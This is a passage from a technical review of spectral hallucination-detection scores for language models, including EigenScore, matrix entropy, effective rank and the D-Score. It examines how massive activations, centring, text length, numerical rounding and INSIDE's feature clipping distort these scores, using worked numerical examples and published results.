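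They then correlated the change in norm from one layer to the next with the change in entropy. The correlation averaged −0.9 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Llama-3-8B was an exception, because its first token has a very large norm in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. Using changes instead of levels is sensible, since two quantities that both drift with depth would correlate anyway. But most models have only one or two large jumps in norm, so those few layers must largely determine the correlation.

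The pattern was similar for code, web prose and competition maths. It also appeared in Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, although the researchers ran these larger models on only one prompt.

Comparing the entropy bound with measured entropy is more informative for hallucination detection. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, averaged over 100 texts, the two nearly coincided, and leaving out the alignment term (α = 0) made little difference. Without that term, the bound depends only on c and r. So in these layers, two responses with the same number of tokens and the same ratio of first-token norm to everything else should get nearly the same entropy, regardless of their content. A small remaining difference could still separate true responses from false ones, but it would have to be detectable despite large variation in c.

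The causal evidence comes from the Llama-3-8B experiment in the previous section, where removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, where massive activations build up in stages, blocking one stage reduced the compression and blocking all of them eliminated it.

The units of these entropy figures are unclear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give them in bits, but some of their plots show normalized entropy. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) follows their method and divides the entropy by its maximum, log r. If 0.5 means half of the maximum, a text of 100 tokens has an effective rank of 10 without the massive activation. If it means half a bit, the effective rank is only 1.4, and the hidden states are still very concentrated for some other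 reason. On either reading, the drop to 0.02 means that they collapse to nearly one direction.

The intervention also changes the other tokens' hidden states, because those tokens attend to the start token. Dropping the start token's column from the matrix without changing the model would isolate that column's direct effect on the spectral statistics.

### Other explanations of low entropy

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, had earlier found that entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia models, and interpreted the dip as the model filtering out unneeded information. When they measured entropy inside each layer, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks showed only mild compression, and the sharp drop came after the layer had added them to the residual stream. This fits the massive-activation account well, because massive activations persist in the residual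 stream.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in Qwen2.5-Math than in the general Qwen2.5 model, and suggest that the maths model preserves more context. Wu and colleagues trained two models with about two billion parameters, one conventional and one with narrower middle layers. Normalized entropy was near zero in the middle layers of the conventional model but not in those of the narrower one, which they interpret as a sign that the narrower model uses its available dimensions more evenly. In both cases, a smaller massive activation at the first token would also raise entropy, even if the other tokens were unchanged. Measuring the first token's norm would help distinguish this explanation from the ones the papers give.

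### One example through every statistic

Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are perpendicular to each other and all have norm 10. The Gram matrix has 100 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all 100 eigenvalues equal 100. If the first token's norm rises to 1,000 and its direction stays the same, the first eigenvalue becomes 1,000,000 and the other 99 stay at 100. A ratio of 100 between the norms is modest for a real model.

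The table shows how each statistic changes. The last column is for a text extended to 200 tokens, where the extra tokens are also perpendicular and have norm 10. All the numbers are calculated from the definitions, not measured on a model.

| Statistic | 100 tokens, all of norm 10 | First token has norm 1,000 | Same first token, 200 tokens in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top direction's share | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
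| Matrix entropy (natural log) | 4.61 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 100 | 19.7 | 64.1 |
| D-Score, τ = 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean natural-log eigenvalue | 4.61 | 4.70 | 4.65 |

The other 99 tokens are equally spread out in both columns. But matrix entropy divides every eigenvalue by a total that includes the massive token, so the share of each ordinary direction falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The D-Score divides by the largest singular value, which has a similar effect.

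The massive token affects one of the 100 terms in the log-determinant. Its eigenvalue grows by a factor of 10,000, which adds ln 10,000 = 9.21 to the sum and 0.09 to the mean. Halving the norms of the 99 ordinary tokens would lower the mean by 1.37, about 15 times as much. Even if the vectors aren't perpendicular, as they are in this example, multiplying one token's vector by g multiplies the determinant by g², so the mean log eigenvalue of m tokens always rises by (2 ln g)/m.

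The effective rank computed from singular values, which Wang and colleagues use, lies in between. The massive token's singular value is 100 times an ordinary one and its eigenvalue 10,000 times, so it takes up about half of the singular-value total but 99% of the eigenvalue total. Eigenvalues are squared singular values, and squaring concentrates a distribution, so the singular-value version can never be smaller than the eigenvalue version. Skean and colleagues state the opposite inequality as a theorem, but it can't hold in general under the Roy and Vetterli definition they cite. In the table's counterexample, the singular-value version is 19.7 and the eigenvalue version is 1.1.

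In this example, the D-Score is the most sensitive, followed by entropy and effective rank from eigenvalues, then effective rank from singular values, and finally the log-determinant. The D-Score's position depends on τ. With τ = 10, it stays at 100 until the first token's norm passes 100, then drops straight to 1. At a norm of exactly 100, effective rank from eigenvalues has already fallen to 19.7.

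The order reverses for very small eigenvalues. The log-determinant is robust to a dominant direction but not to near-duplicate tokens, which can produce such eigenvalues. If one of the 100 equal eigenvalues falls from 100 to 0.01, effective rank from eigenvalues drops from 100 to about 99, while the mean log eigenvalue falls by 0.09, as much as the massive token raised it.

### What entropy follows when one token dominates

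Entropy still varies between texts after a massive token has compressed it, and a detector can still rank responses by it. To see what the ranking would reflect, suppose that the ordinary tokens' squared norm R lies equally in k directions, all perpendicular to the massive token. When M is much larger than R,

matrix entropy ≈ (R/M) × (1 + ln(kM/R))

The quantity of interest, k, is the spread of the ordinary tokens, and it appears only inside a logarithm. R multiplies the whole expression and grows with every added token and with the tokens' norms.

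In the example, doubling the text from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the entropy from 0.10 to 0.20. Confining the 99 ordinary tokens in the 100-token text to ten directions lowers the entropy only from 0.10 to 0.08. A 200-token text confined to ten directions scores 0.14, so a long, very repetitive response would look more spread out than a short one in which every token is different.

Dividing entropy by its maximum doesn't remove the effect of text length when there is a massive token. Normalized entropy still rises from 0.022 for the shorter text to 0.038 for the longer one, whereas it is 1 at both lengths without a massive token. Skean and colleagues also found that normalized entropy rose with prompt length in Pythia-410M, though more slowly than raw entropy.

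The formula can also reconcile two findings about repetition. Skean and colleagues found that more repeated tokens in a prompt lowered entropy in the middle layers, whereas Yeats and colleagues found that repeating a whole response raised it. If prompt length is fixed, repeating tokens reduces k and leaves R roughly the same. Repeating a whole response adds tokens, which increases R.

Small variations in the massive activation from text to text can also add noticeable noise to an entropy, though they barely affect a log-determinant. In Llama-2-7B, the activation's standard deviation was about 5.5% of its mean. Raising the first token's norm by 5.5% in the example lowers the entropy by 9%, about as much as deleting nine ordinary tokens, but changes the mean log eigenvalue by only 0.001.

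Dependence on text length can lower or raise a score's AUROC, according to the dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple statistics of response length, such as its mean and standard deviation, could match or beat elaborate detectors on common question-answering benchmarks. On such data, a score that mostly follows length could do well, and researchers could easily mistake its success for evidence about the geometry of hallucination.

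### What the D-Score counts when one token dominates

A massive token undermines the D-Score's independence of vector length, because its norm stays nearly fixed while the norms of the other tokens vary.

In the example, σ₁ is 1,000 and τ is 10, so the cutoff for counting a singular value, σ₁/τ, is 100. No ordinary direction reaches it, so the score is 1 for any number of tokens. Setting τ to 100 lowers the cutoff to 10 and brings the score back to 100. But the cutoff is now effectively fixed, so if the norm of the ordinary tokens fell from 10 to 9.9, the score would return to 1. Singular values in a real text differ from each other, so the change would be more gradual, but the score would still depend on the length of the ordinary vectors.

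Raimondi and colleagues prove that the D-Score is at most τ² times the stable rank. The stable rank is the total squared norm divided by σ₁², which equals 1/p₁. When a massive token brings p₁ close to 1, the limit is about τ², so a tolerance of τ = 3 would allow a score of at most about 9, however long or varied the text.

The argument for using the D-Score has the same problem, because the conflict directions that a false claim is supposed to add raise the score only if their singular values reach the cutoff. In the example with τ = 10, a conflict direction shared by all 99 ordinary tokens would need a component of norm 10 in each one, which is as large as the token itself.

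Choosing a suitable layer can avoid the problem. In the last layers of many models, where the norms are more equal, a moderate τ again counts ordinary directions. Raimondi and colleagues recommend choosing τ and the layer on validation data, which may select such settings. They leave centred and normalized matrices to future work.

### The log-determinant and text length

The massive token's contribution to the mean log eigenvalue is divided by the number of tokens, so it falls from 0.18 in a text of 50 tokens to 0.09 at 100 and 0.05 at 200. Short texts therefore score slightly higher on this statistic, whereas matrix entropy is higher for long texts.

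The Hidden Score and matrix entropy gave opposite results on the shortened and repeated responses used by Yeats and colleagues. The contrast was greatest on the multiplication questions, where the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 99% for the shortened responses and 0% for the repeated ones, and matrix entropy had the reverse.

The massive token can't fully explain the disagreement between the two statistics, because it barely changes the log-determinant and repetition lowers the Hidden Score anyway. Recomputing both statistics without the first token would show how much of the disagreement that token causes.

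### Dominant directions that are not single tokens or coordinates

A massive activation sits in one or two coordinates, but the eigenvalues would be the same if a rotation spread it across many. For a rotation Q, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so (QH)ᵀ(QH) = HᵀH. EigenScore is an exception because it first subtracts the average of each vector's entries, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

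The proof of the theorem doesn't require the first token's direction either. For any direction u of length 1,

σ₁² ≥ Σ (hᵢ · u)²

If u is a coordinate axis, the right-hand side is the sum of the squared values in that dimension. So if an outlier dimension holds 80% of the total squared norm, the top share is at least 80%.

A component common to all tokens can produce almost the same spectrum as a single massive token. In the earlier example of 100 perpendicular tokens of norm 10, adding to each token the same vector of norm 100, perpendicular to all of them, gives a top eigenvalue of 1,000,100 and leaves the other 99 at 100. Every statistic in the table then has nearly the same value as with one token of norm 1,000, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which irregularity is present.

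Entropy depends strongly on text length only when the dominant direction comes from a massive token of fixed size. When it comes from a common component, increasing the text to 200 tokens roughly doubles that component's eigenvalue along with everything else, and entropy rises only from 0.100 to 0.107.

### Scores over sampled answers

A matrix with one column per answer has about ten eigenvalues, so a single eigenvalue has much more influence on the log-determinant. Suppose one of the ten answers ends on a token with massive activations, and this multiplies one eigenvalue by 10,000. EigenScore then rises by 0.4 in the base-10 units of the examples above, which is about a third of the 1.23 gap between the consistent hockey answers and the scattered iron answers.

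A common component is the more usual problem in this kind of matrix. Suppose ten answers have perpendicular individual parts of norm 10 and all share a component of norm 100. Apart from the shared component, the answers are as different as possible. Yet their effective rank is 2.8 from singular values and 1.07 from eigenvalues, out of a maximum of 10, so it would be badly wrong to read effective rank as the number of distinct meanings here.

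Questions may still rank in the same order if the common component is about equally strong for all of them. Wang and colleagues compared their effective rank with EigenScore on ten sampled answers, using the last token's hidden state from the middle layer for both. The average AUROCs differed by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in each of three models. A matrix of final tokens rarely includes a token with massive activations, so a formula's sensitivity to a dominant direction seems to matter much less there than it probably does in a matrix of all the tokens in a text.

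## Centring and the component that all answers share

EigenScore's centring step does not remove the component that all answers share. The matrix Z has one column per answer and one row per dimension, so it can be centred in two ways. Centring across features subtracts the mean of an answer's d entries from each of those entries. Centring across answers subtracts each dimension's mean over all K answers. Honeine (2014) notes in a footnote to *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* that the side on which the centring matrix multiplies the data determines which mean it removes. In EigenScore's formula, Σ = ZᵀJZ, the centring matrix J is on the feature side, so it removes each answer's mean across features.

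The usual covariance matrix of a set of response vectors is computed by subtracting the average response, but Σ is computed by subtracting a different mean. Chen and colleagues still call Σ a covariance matrix, and Sriramanan and colleagues describe it as "the centered covariance matrix across multiple model responses", so a reader could easily think that the average response has been removed.

### What survives the subtraction

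Let y₁, …, y_K be the answers' vectors after feature centring. Write each one as a shared part plus a deviation, yₖ = c + eₖ, where c is the average over the K answers and the deviations eₖ sum to zero. The entry of Σ for answers j and k is then

yⱼ · yₖ = ‖c‖² + c · eⱼ + c · eₖ + eⱼ · eₖ

Centring across answers would leave only the last of the four terms, whereas feature centring keeps them all. If the ten answers are identical, every entry of Σ equals ‖c‖², so Σ has one eigenvalue of K‖c‖² and the rest are zero.

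Feature centring also barely changes an outlier dimension. If one entry in a 4,096-entry vector is 50 and the others average zero, the mean is 0.012, and subtracting it turns 50 into 49.99.

The log-determinant limits how much the shared part can matter. Let S be the score after centring across answers as well. Then

EigenScore = S + (1/K) log(s/α)

where s lies between α and α + K‖c‖². To see why, rotate the K axes of the answer matrix so that one of them points along (1, 1, …, 1). The data column on that axis is √K c, because the deviations cancel. In the other K − 1 columns c cancels, which leaves only combinations of deviations. A Gram determinant is a product of squared distances, as in the formula for the Hidden Score, so c affects a single factor. That factor is largest when c is perpendicular to all the deviations. Centring across answers replaces the c column with zeros, which reduces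 its factor to α.

### The eigenvalues in the INSIDE case studies

Chen and colleagues printed the eigenvalues for several questions they put to LLaMA-7B. For the hockey question, where every answer was "the detroit red wings", one eigenvalue is 5.235 and the other nine are 0.001. Centring across answers would have turned all ten vectors into zeros, giving ten eigenvalues of 0.001 and a score of −3.00 instead of −2.63. The shared component therefore stayed in the matrix, and it accounts for the whole difference of 0.37.

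The same number suggests that the computation also divided the matrix by d − 1, as in an ordinary covariance over features, although the formula omits this step. If Σ is exactly ZᵀJZ, an eigenvalue of 5.235 means that the 4,096 entries of the answer's vector have a standard deviation of about 0.011. With the division, the standard deviation is 0.72, which is much more plausible because Sun and colleagues measured a median magnitude of 0.2 in Llama-2-7B, a model of the same design. The calculations below assume this division.

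For the question about iron absorption, the eigenvalues are 3.716, 0.434, 0.378, 0.175, 0.099, 0.042, 0.025 and three values of 0.001. A theorem in Honeine bounds the eigenvalues that centring across answers would give. Each lies between the uncentred eigenvalue of the same rank and the next one down. There were only seven different answers, so their deviations from the mean span at most six directions, and at least four centred eigenvalues must be at the floor of 0.001. The score would therefore be between −1.75 and −1.54, compared with −1.40 without centring.

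Centring across answers would widen the gap between the iron and hockey questions slightly, from 1.23 to between 1.25 and 1.46, but the original formula already separates them well. All the scores would fall, so anyone who made this change would have to recalibrate the threshold of −1.74.

The shared component probably has little effect on AUROC. Doubling s changes EigenScore by only 0.03, so the component mostly adds a similar amount to every question's score. It could still reorder questions with close scores, such as the iron question at −1.40 and a question about a fantasy series at −1.41.

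### EigenScore and the number of different answers

The largest eigenvalue tends to fall as answers diverge, while the score rises. The table lists ten of the case studies in order of score. The second column counts distinct strings, so "substitute" and "a substitute" count as different, as do "in the liver" and "small intestine".

| Question | Different strings among the ten answers | Largest eigenvalue | EigenScore |
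| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | 5.24 | −2.63 |
| A good that can replace another | 2 | 5.11 | −2.40 |
| Whom the US won independence from | 3 | 4.47 | −2.23 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency" | 5 | 3.63 | −1.85 |
| Body part with most of the motor cortex | 5 | 3.76 | −1.69 |
| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night" | 6 | 3.33 | −1.61 |
| When Mass in Latin ended | 6 | 3.80 | −1.59 |
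| Second book in the Alchemyst series | 6 | 2.09 | −1.41 |
| Where the body absorbs iron | 7 | 3.72 | −1.40 |
| Start and end of the Highway of Heroes | 9 | 3.32 | −1.05 |

In every row, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of different strings. This is because identical answers to the same prompt give identical hidden states, so a repeated answer adds no new direction, while different strings almost always give vectors in different directions, even if they have the same meaning.

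The sum of the eigenvalues stays between 3.9 and 5.3 in all ten cases. When answers diverge, some of that total moves from the largest eigenvalue to the others. The drop in the largest eigenvalue is small on a log scale. It is 29% lower for the iron question than for the hockey question, which lowers the score by 0.015, while raising a single eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.2.

A crude rule that flags a question when its ten answers include six or more different strings would agree with EigenScore's threshold on nine of these ten questions, all except the one about the motor cortex. Chen and colleagues chose the examples, so this can't show that the count would match EigenScore on a full dataset. They found that EigenScore beat lexical similarity, which measures the overlap in wording between answers, by 5.6 points of AUROC on one dataset, so the hidden states may well add something.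 But counting different strings takes little compute and would be a useful baseline for short answers. With paragraph-length answers, all ten strings usually differ, so the count is usually ten and only the sizes of the eigenvalues can distinguish one question from another.

Small differences in spelling can also affect the score. The answers to the "quietly into the night" question included both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", and the sixth eigenvalue was only 0.005. That eigenvalue probably comes from the extra period. If so, the period raised the score by 0.07.

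### What the floor α does

The constant α sets how much a new direction adds to the score. An eigenvalue λ above the floor adds (1/K) log₁₀(λ/α), so lowering α increases the amount each additional string adds, even if its meaning differs only slightly.

This matters because implementations scale the matrix differently. LM-Polygraph's code also centres across features but doesn't divide by d − 1. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, its eigenvalues are therefore 4,095 times as large before α is added, so the floor is 4,095 times lower relative to them. The code uses natural logarithms; in base-10 units, the one extra string in the "substitute" example raises its score by 0.58, compared with 0.22 in the printed results.

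The relative floor can reverse the ranking of two questions. Suppose question A has five different answers that produce four smaller eigenvalues of 0.2 each, and question B has seven similar phrasings that produce six smaller eigenvalues of 0.02 each. With division by d − 1, these eigenvalues add 0.92 to A's score and 0.78 to B's, so A looks more suspect. Without the division, they add 2.37 to A's score and 2.95 to B's, so B looks more suspect.

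EigenScore remains a standard baseline. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 16 detectors compared on the same prompts, generated answers and labels. Even with these controls, two versions of EigenScore could still rank the same answers differently because they use different divisors.

### Level and variation in an outlier dimension

An outlier dimension's level (a large value in every answer) and its variation (values that differ between answers) have very different effects on EigenScore.

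If ten identical answers, as in the hockey example, all have a value of 50 in one extra dimension, every entry of the matrix increases by 2,500/4,095, or about 0.61. The largest eigenvalue rises from 5.2 to 11.3, and the score rises by 0.03.

Now suppose the dimension is 10 in five answers and −10 in the other five. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is 10. The squares sum to 1,000, which creates a second eigenvalue of 1,000/4,095, or about 0.24, and the score rises by 0.24. That is slightly more than the effect of a real second answer in the "substitute" example. So a dimension with 4% of the squared magnitude has seven times the effect, because it raises an eigenvalue that was at the floor instead of one that was already large.

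Even a standard deviation of 0.64 in one dimension would double an eigenvalue at the floor and raise the score by 0.03, the same increase as from the constant value of 50.

Centring across answers removes the effect of the constant 50 but leaves the values of 10 and −10 unchanged, even if they reflect only the answers' length or final punctuation.

*Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) introduces Efficient EigenScore, a variant that addresses both the level and the variation of each dimension. It approximates the log-determinant without computing all the eigenvalues, to reduce computation when the score is used during training. Its first steps are to subtract each dimension's mean over the K answers, divide by its standard deviation over the same answers, and then divide the whole matrix by its largest singular value.

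A dimension that varies by 0.001 then counts as much as one that varies by 10. The procedure also discards the size of a disagreement when there are only two different answers. Each dimension then takes two values, which after standardization depend only on how many answers are in each group. The matrix has a single nonzero singular value, which the last step sets to 1. "Substitute" versus "a substitute" would therefore get the same score as "yes" versus "no". If all ten answers are identical, every standard deviation is zero and the division is undefined.

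Mohammadzadeh and colleagues report that their variant of EigenScore correlates closely with the original, but say it can be treated as a separate metric. The correlation can't isolate the effect of centring, because the variant also changes the scaling and approximates the spectrum.

### Variation from rounding

Number formats can create variation between answers that is unrelated to their content. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192, it can represent only multiples of 32. A value near 8,000, like the largest that Li and Subramani measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, can therefore change by 32 if a tiny difference in the calculation moves it across a rounding boundary.

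Such differences occur even when the input is the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the order of addition affects a rounded sum, and that bfloat16 has larger rounding errors than 32-bit numbers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how the number of texts processed together can change that order. Two copies of an answer could get different hidden states if they are processed in different batches.

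Converting the hidden states to a more precise format afterwards doesn't undo the rounding. LM-Polygraph's code, for example, computes its matrix with 64-bit numbers, but two values that the model has already rounded to 8,000 and 8,032 still differ by 32.

The effect of rounding on the score depends on the centring. Suppose ten otherwise identical answers have values near 8,000 in one dimension, and rounding makes five of those values 32 larger than the other five. After centring across answers, the values are 16 and −16. They create an eigenvalue of about 0.63 and raise the score by 0.28, more than a real second answer did. With feature centring and division by d − 1, the score rises by less than 0.001, because the shared value of 8,000 is still in the matrix and the rounding differences lie in the same dimension, so the ten vectors remain almost parallel.

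The shared component therefore gives some protection against rounding. Centring across answers would remove this protection, which also depends on the floor. Without the division by d − 1, the same differences raise the feature-centred score by 0.19 in base-10 units.

Rounding doesn't seem to have affected the INSIDE examples. The eigenvalues at the floor equal 0.001 to nine digits, so the repeated answers must have had essentially identical vectors. Rounding is also unlikely to matter for most final tokens, which don't have values near 8,000, but the risk is greater when answers end on a token with massive activations.

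### Is EigenScore a differential entropy?

Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore as a measure of the answers' differential entropy, which extends Shannon's measure of uncertainty to continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix C, it is

½ log det C + (d/2)(log 2π + 1)

The centring step is a problem for this claim. Adding the same vector to every answer shifts the distribution without changing its spread, so its differential entropy stays the same. But EigenScore changes, as in the example with a constant value of 50.

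The difference in size between C, which is d × d, and Σ, which is K × K, is a less serious problem than it appears, because the two kinds of matrix have the same nonzero eigenvalues for the same centred data, apart from a constant factor. Ten answers give at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. With d = 4,096, at least 4,087 eigenvalues of C are therefore zero, which makes the entropy minus infinity for every question.

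Adding α fixes this. If the matrix is centred across answers, the regularized score equals, up to a positive factor and a constant, the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to the answers with independent noise added in every dimension. The noise has a variance of α(d − 1)/K, or 0.41, and its standard deviation of 0.64 is nearly as large as the 0.72 among the entries of the hockey answer's vector. So α = 0.001 matters much more than its small value suggests. In LM-Polygraph's version, which doesn't divide by d − 1, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

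The original feature-centred score differs from this entropy only by the term (1/K) log(s/α). The entropy claim is therefore wrong as stated, but it is a reasonable approximation when that term is similar across questions.

EigenScore's formula is correct for another distribution, that of a randomly chosen dimension's values in the ten answers. Each of the 4,096 dimensions is then one point in ten-dimensional space. Feature centring and division by d − 1 are the right way to estimate the covariance of these points, and 4,096 points are plenty for a 10 × 10 matrix. The entropy is low when the values in one answer are easy to predict from those in the others. This is a sensible measure of agreement, but it treats the dimensions as interchangeable draws from a Gaussian. An outlier dimension is then an extreme data point, and covariance estimates are very sensitive to such points.

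Honeine discusses entropy component analysis, a method that needs uncentred data to estimate entropy. It uses the squared length of the mean vector to estimate the integral of the squared probability density, and calculates one form of entropy from that integral. Centring would make that length zero and the estimated entropy infinite. But the method relies on kernel functions that estimate a density, and it doesn't use a log-determinant, so it isn't a reason to leave the shared component in EigenScore.

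Even with the right mean, Gaussian entropy is a poor match for uncertainty over a few discrete answers. If a model gives two answers five times each, the Shannon entropy is 1 bit, and if the split is nine to one, it is 0.47 bits. EigenScore differs by only about 0.04 between these cases, but a single different answer can raise it by 0.2 compared with complete agreement.

### Centring across tokens

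Scores computed over the tokens of one response, such as the Hidden Score and the D-Score, usually don't use centring. EigenTrack, by Ettori and colleagues, uses (1/N)HᵀH without subtracting a mean.

Whether centring would help the D-Score depends on what produces the dominant direction. The previous section compared two sets of 100 tokens with nearly the same spectrum, one containing a single token of norm 1,000 and the other a component of norm 100 shared by all tokens. Subtracting the mean over tokens would remove the shared component completely and, with τ = 10, raise the D-Score from 1 to 99. In the set with one massive token, it would reduce the largest eigenvalue only from 1,000,000 to about 990,000, and the D-Score would stay at 1.

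Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and left centring to future work. In the middle layers of the Llama models, the first token dominates the spectrum, so centring alone would probably change little. It could do more in the last layers, where token norms are more similar.

Centring the vectors this way requires a further change to the Hidden Score. Centred vectors sum to zero, so their Gram matrix always has a zero eigenvalue, whose logarithm is minus infinity. One would have to leave out that eigenvalue or add a constant such as α.

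Tokens are more spread out for some subjects than for others, and centring them within a response doesn't remove this difference either. Centring therefore can't replace the correction by Yeats and colleagues, which used altered copies of each response.

A massive token can make centring counterproductive because it distorts the mean. The sample code on Ecosyste.ms' *Diff-eRank* page, for a metric based on effective rank, subtracts the mean over tokens and then scales every token to length 1. In the set with one massive token, centring subtracts a vector of norm about 10 from 99 perpendicular tokens of norm 10, which gives them a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to each other. After scaling, the effective rank computed from eigenvalues is about 19, whereas scaling without centring gives 100.

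## Clipping extreme activations

Clipping replaces any value beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. INSIDE, which introduced EigenScore, includes a clipping step, and the main AUROC figures that Chen and colleagues report for EigenScore depend on it. In INSIDE, clipping works by changing the model's answers rather than by keeping large values out of the covariance matrix.

### How INSIDE clips hidden states

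EigenScore can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in all ten answers, as in the hockey example. Chen and colleagues noticed many extreme values in the penultimate layer of LLaMA-7B and suggested that these make the model overconfident. Their remedy, which they call feature clipping, has three steps:

1. While the model generates text, a memory bank stores the penultimate-layer hidden states of 3,000 tokens. New tokens push out old ones.
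2. For each dimension, the method finds the values that cut off the top 0.2% and the bottom 0.2% of the stored values, or about six values on each side. These are the thresholds h_max and h_min.
3. In each new hidden state, the method replaces values above h_max with h_max and values below h_min with h_min.

Chen and colleagues base the 0.2% threshold on the three-sigma rule. In a bell curve, clipping the top and bottom 0.2% affects values more than 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

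The thresholds depend on which questions came earlier, so the same question could get a different score at another point in the dataset. If the bank stores every generated token, ten five-token answers for each question take up 50 places, and the bank covers only about 60 questions.

### The origin of clipping in image classification

The idea of clipping extreme activations comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) studied image classifiers, mainly ResNet-50. The units in the penultimate layer had similar average activations for familiar kinds of image, but a few had sharp positive spikes for unfamiliar kinds. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of these activations, so a few spikes can produce a confident prediction for an image that belongs to none of its classes.

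ReAct replaces each activation x with min(x, c), using the same c for every unit. It sets c at a percentile of the activations for familiar images. The 90th percentile worked best, raising average AUROC from 86.2% without clipping to 93.0%. AUROC was 90.5% at the 99th percentile and 74.1% at the 65th. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images from 75.1% to 73.8%.

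INSIDE differs from ReAct in ways that could weaken the effect. ReAct sets its threshold using only familiar images, so clipping mostly affects unfamiliar ones. INSIDE sets its thresholds using a memory bank that mixes tokens from correct and hallucinated answers. It also clips about 0.4% of values, compared with 10% in ReAct's best setting.

ReAct improves scores computed from the classifier's output and was not designed to repair a covariance matrix. Sun, Guo and Li call the Mahalanobis score, which fits Gaussian distributions to the hidden features, "less compatible" with ReAct because that score doesn't use the classifier's output. EigenScore doesn't use it either.

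### Clipping changes the answers and leaves the scored layer alone

Clipping in the penultimate layer cannot change a token's hidden state in the middle layer, which EigenScore uses, because a transformer computes the middle layer first. Clipping can change the middle-layer hidden states of later tokens only by changing which tokens the model generates. For a given set of ten answers, EigenScore is therefore the same with and without clipping.

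In Chen and colleagues' method, the clipped values must feed into the rest of the model, because their examples show different answers after clipping. They describe clipping as part of computing EigenScore, though, which could suggest that they clip only the recorded vectors.

A small change in the model's output can greatly change how often ten sampled answers start with the same word. Suppose the model's preferred first word leads its only rival by 2 in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. At INSIDE's sampling temperature of 0.5, the preferred word has a probability of 98%, and all ten answers start with it 83% of the time. If clipping reduces the lead to 1, the probability falls to 88%, and all ten start with it only 28% of the time. A second distinct answer typically adds about 0.2 to EigenScore.

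On this view, clipping slightly disturbs the model, and the detector tests whether the answer stays the same. Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, so a useful control would be to raise it without clipping until the answers vary as much as they do with clipping. Chen and colleagues found that temperature strongly affects detection, but they don't report this comparison.

### Three questions before and after clipping

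Chen and colleagues show the effect of clipping on three questions that LLaMA-7B answered very consistently. The detector flags questions that score above −1.74.

| Question | Reference answer | Answer before clipping | Ten answers after clipping | EigenScore before | EigenScore after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top five wine-producing states | Washington | California | California (5), Washington (2), New York (2), Michigan (1) | −2.42 | −1.32 |
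| Who sang on "Great Gig in the Sky" | Clare Torry | Freddie Mercury | "Claire Torry" once, otherwise Freddie Mercury | −2.63 | −2.38 |
| Who you are in Assassin's Creed 4 | Third-person perspective | Edward Kenway | Edward Kenway (4), Connor (4), Ezio (1), Alexander Hamilton (1) | −2.67 | −1.68 |

Chen and colleagues count the answers to the first and third questions as hallucinations that clipping helped identify. But Edward Kenway is the player's character in that game, so the model was right and the reference answer is wrong. Clipping replaced six of ten correct answers with incorrect ones, and the paper then counted it as a success when the detector flagged the original answer. California is the leading wine-producing state, so that answer was incomplete but not false. Freddie Mercury is the only clearly false answer of the three, and the detector still missed it after clipping.

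In the California example, the ten clipped answers contain five different strings, counting "Washington" and "washington" separately, but nine eigenvalues are above the floor of 0.001. In INSIDE's other examples, the two numbers match. Some answers that look identical in print must therefore have had different hidden states, perhaps because the printed versions leave out punctuation. If the four smallest of those nine eigenvalues had been at the floor, the score would have been −1.72, only just high enough to be flagged.

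Chen and colleagues also argue that extreme values are associated with overconfidence. They count an average of 15 extreme values for the Freddie Mercury question and 13 for the California question, compared with 2 and 3 for two questions that got varied answers. But thresholds that clip 0.4% of the stored values should clip about 16 of the 4,096 values in a typical token. If the counts use those thresholds, 15 and 13 are near the expected number, and 2 and 3 are unusually low.

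### How much clipping improves detection

Chen and colleagues tested clipping on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of general-knowledge questions. They counted an answer as correct if a separate language model rated it very similar to the reference answer. Besides EigenScore, they tested lexical similarity and length-normalized entropy, which is based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The table shows AUROC without and with clipping.

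| Model and dataset | Length-normalized entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 68.7 to 70.0 | 74.8 to 76.6 | 79.3 to 80.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, NQ | 72.8 to 73.4 | 73.8 to 74.8 | 75.9 to 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 61.4 to 62.6 | 71.2 to 72.6 | 75.3 to 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, NQ | 74.0 to 74.8 | 71.5 to 72.4 | 77.1 to 77.9 |

Lexical similarity gained more than EigenScore in all four tests, by up to 1.8 points. It uses no hidden states, so a better covariance matrix can't explain its improvement. The gains for EigenScore and length-normalized entropy were almost the same, as expected if all three scores benefited from a change in the answers.

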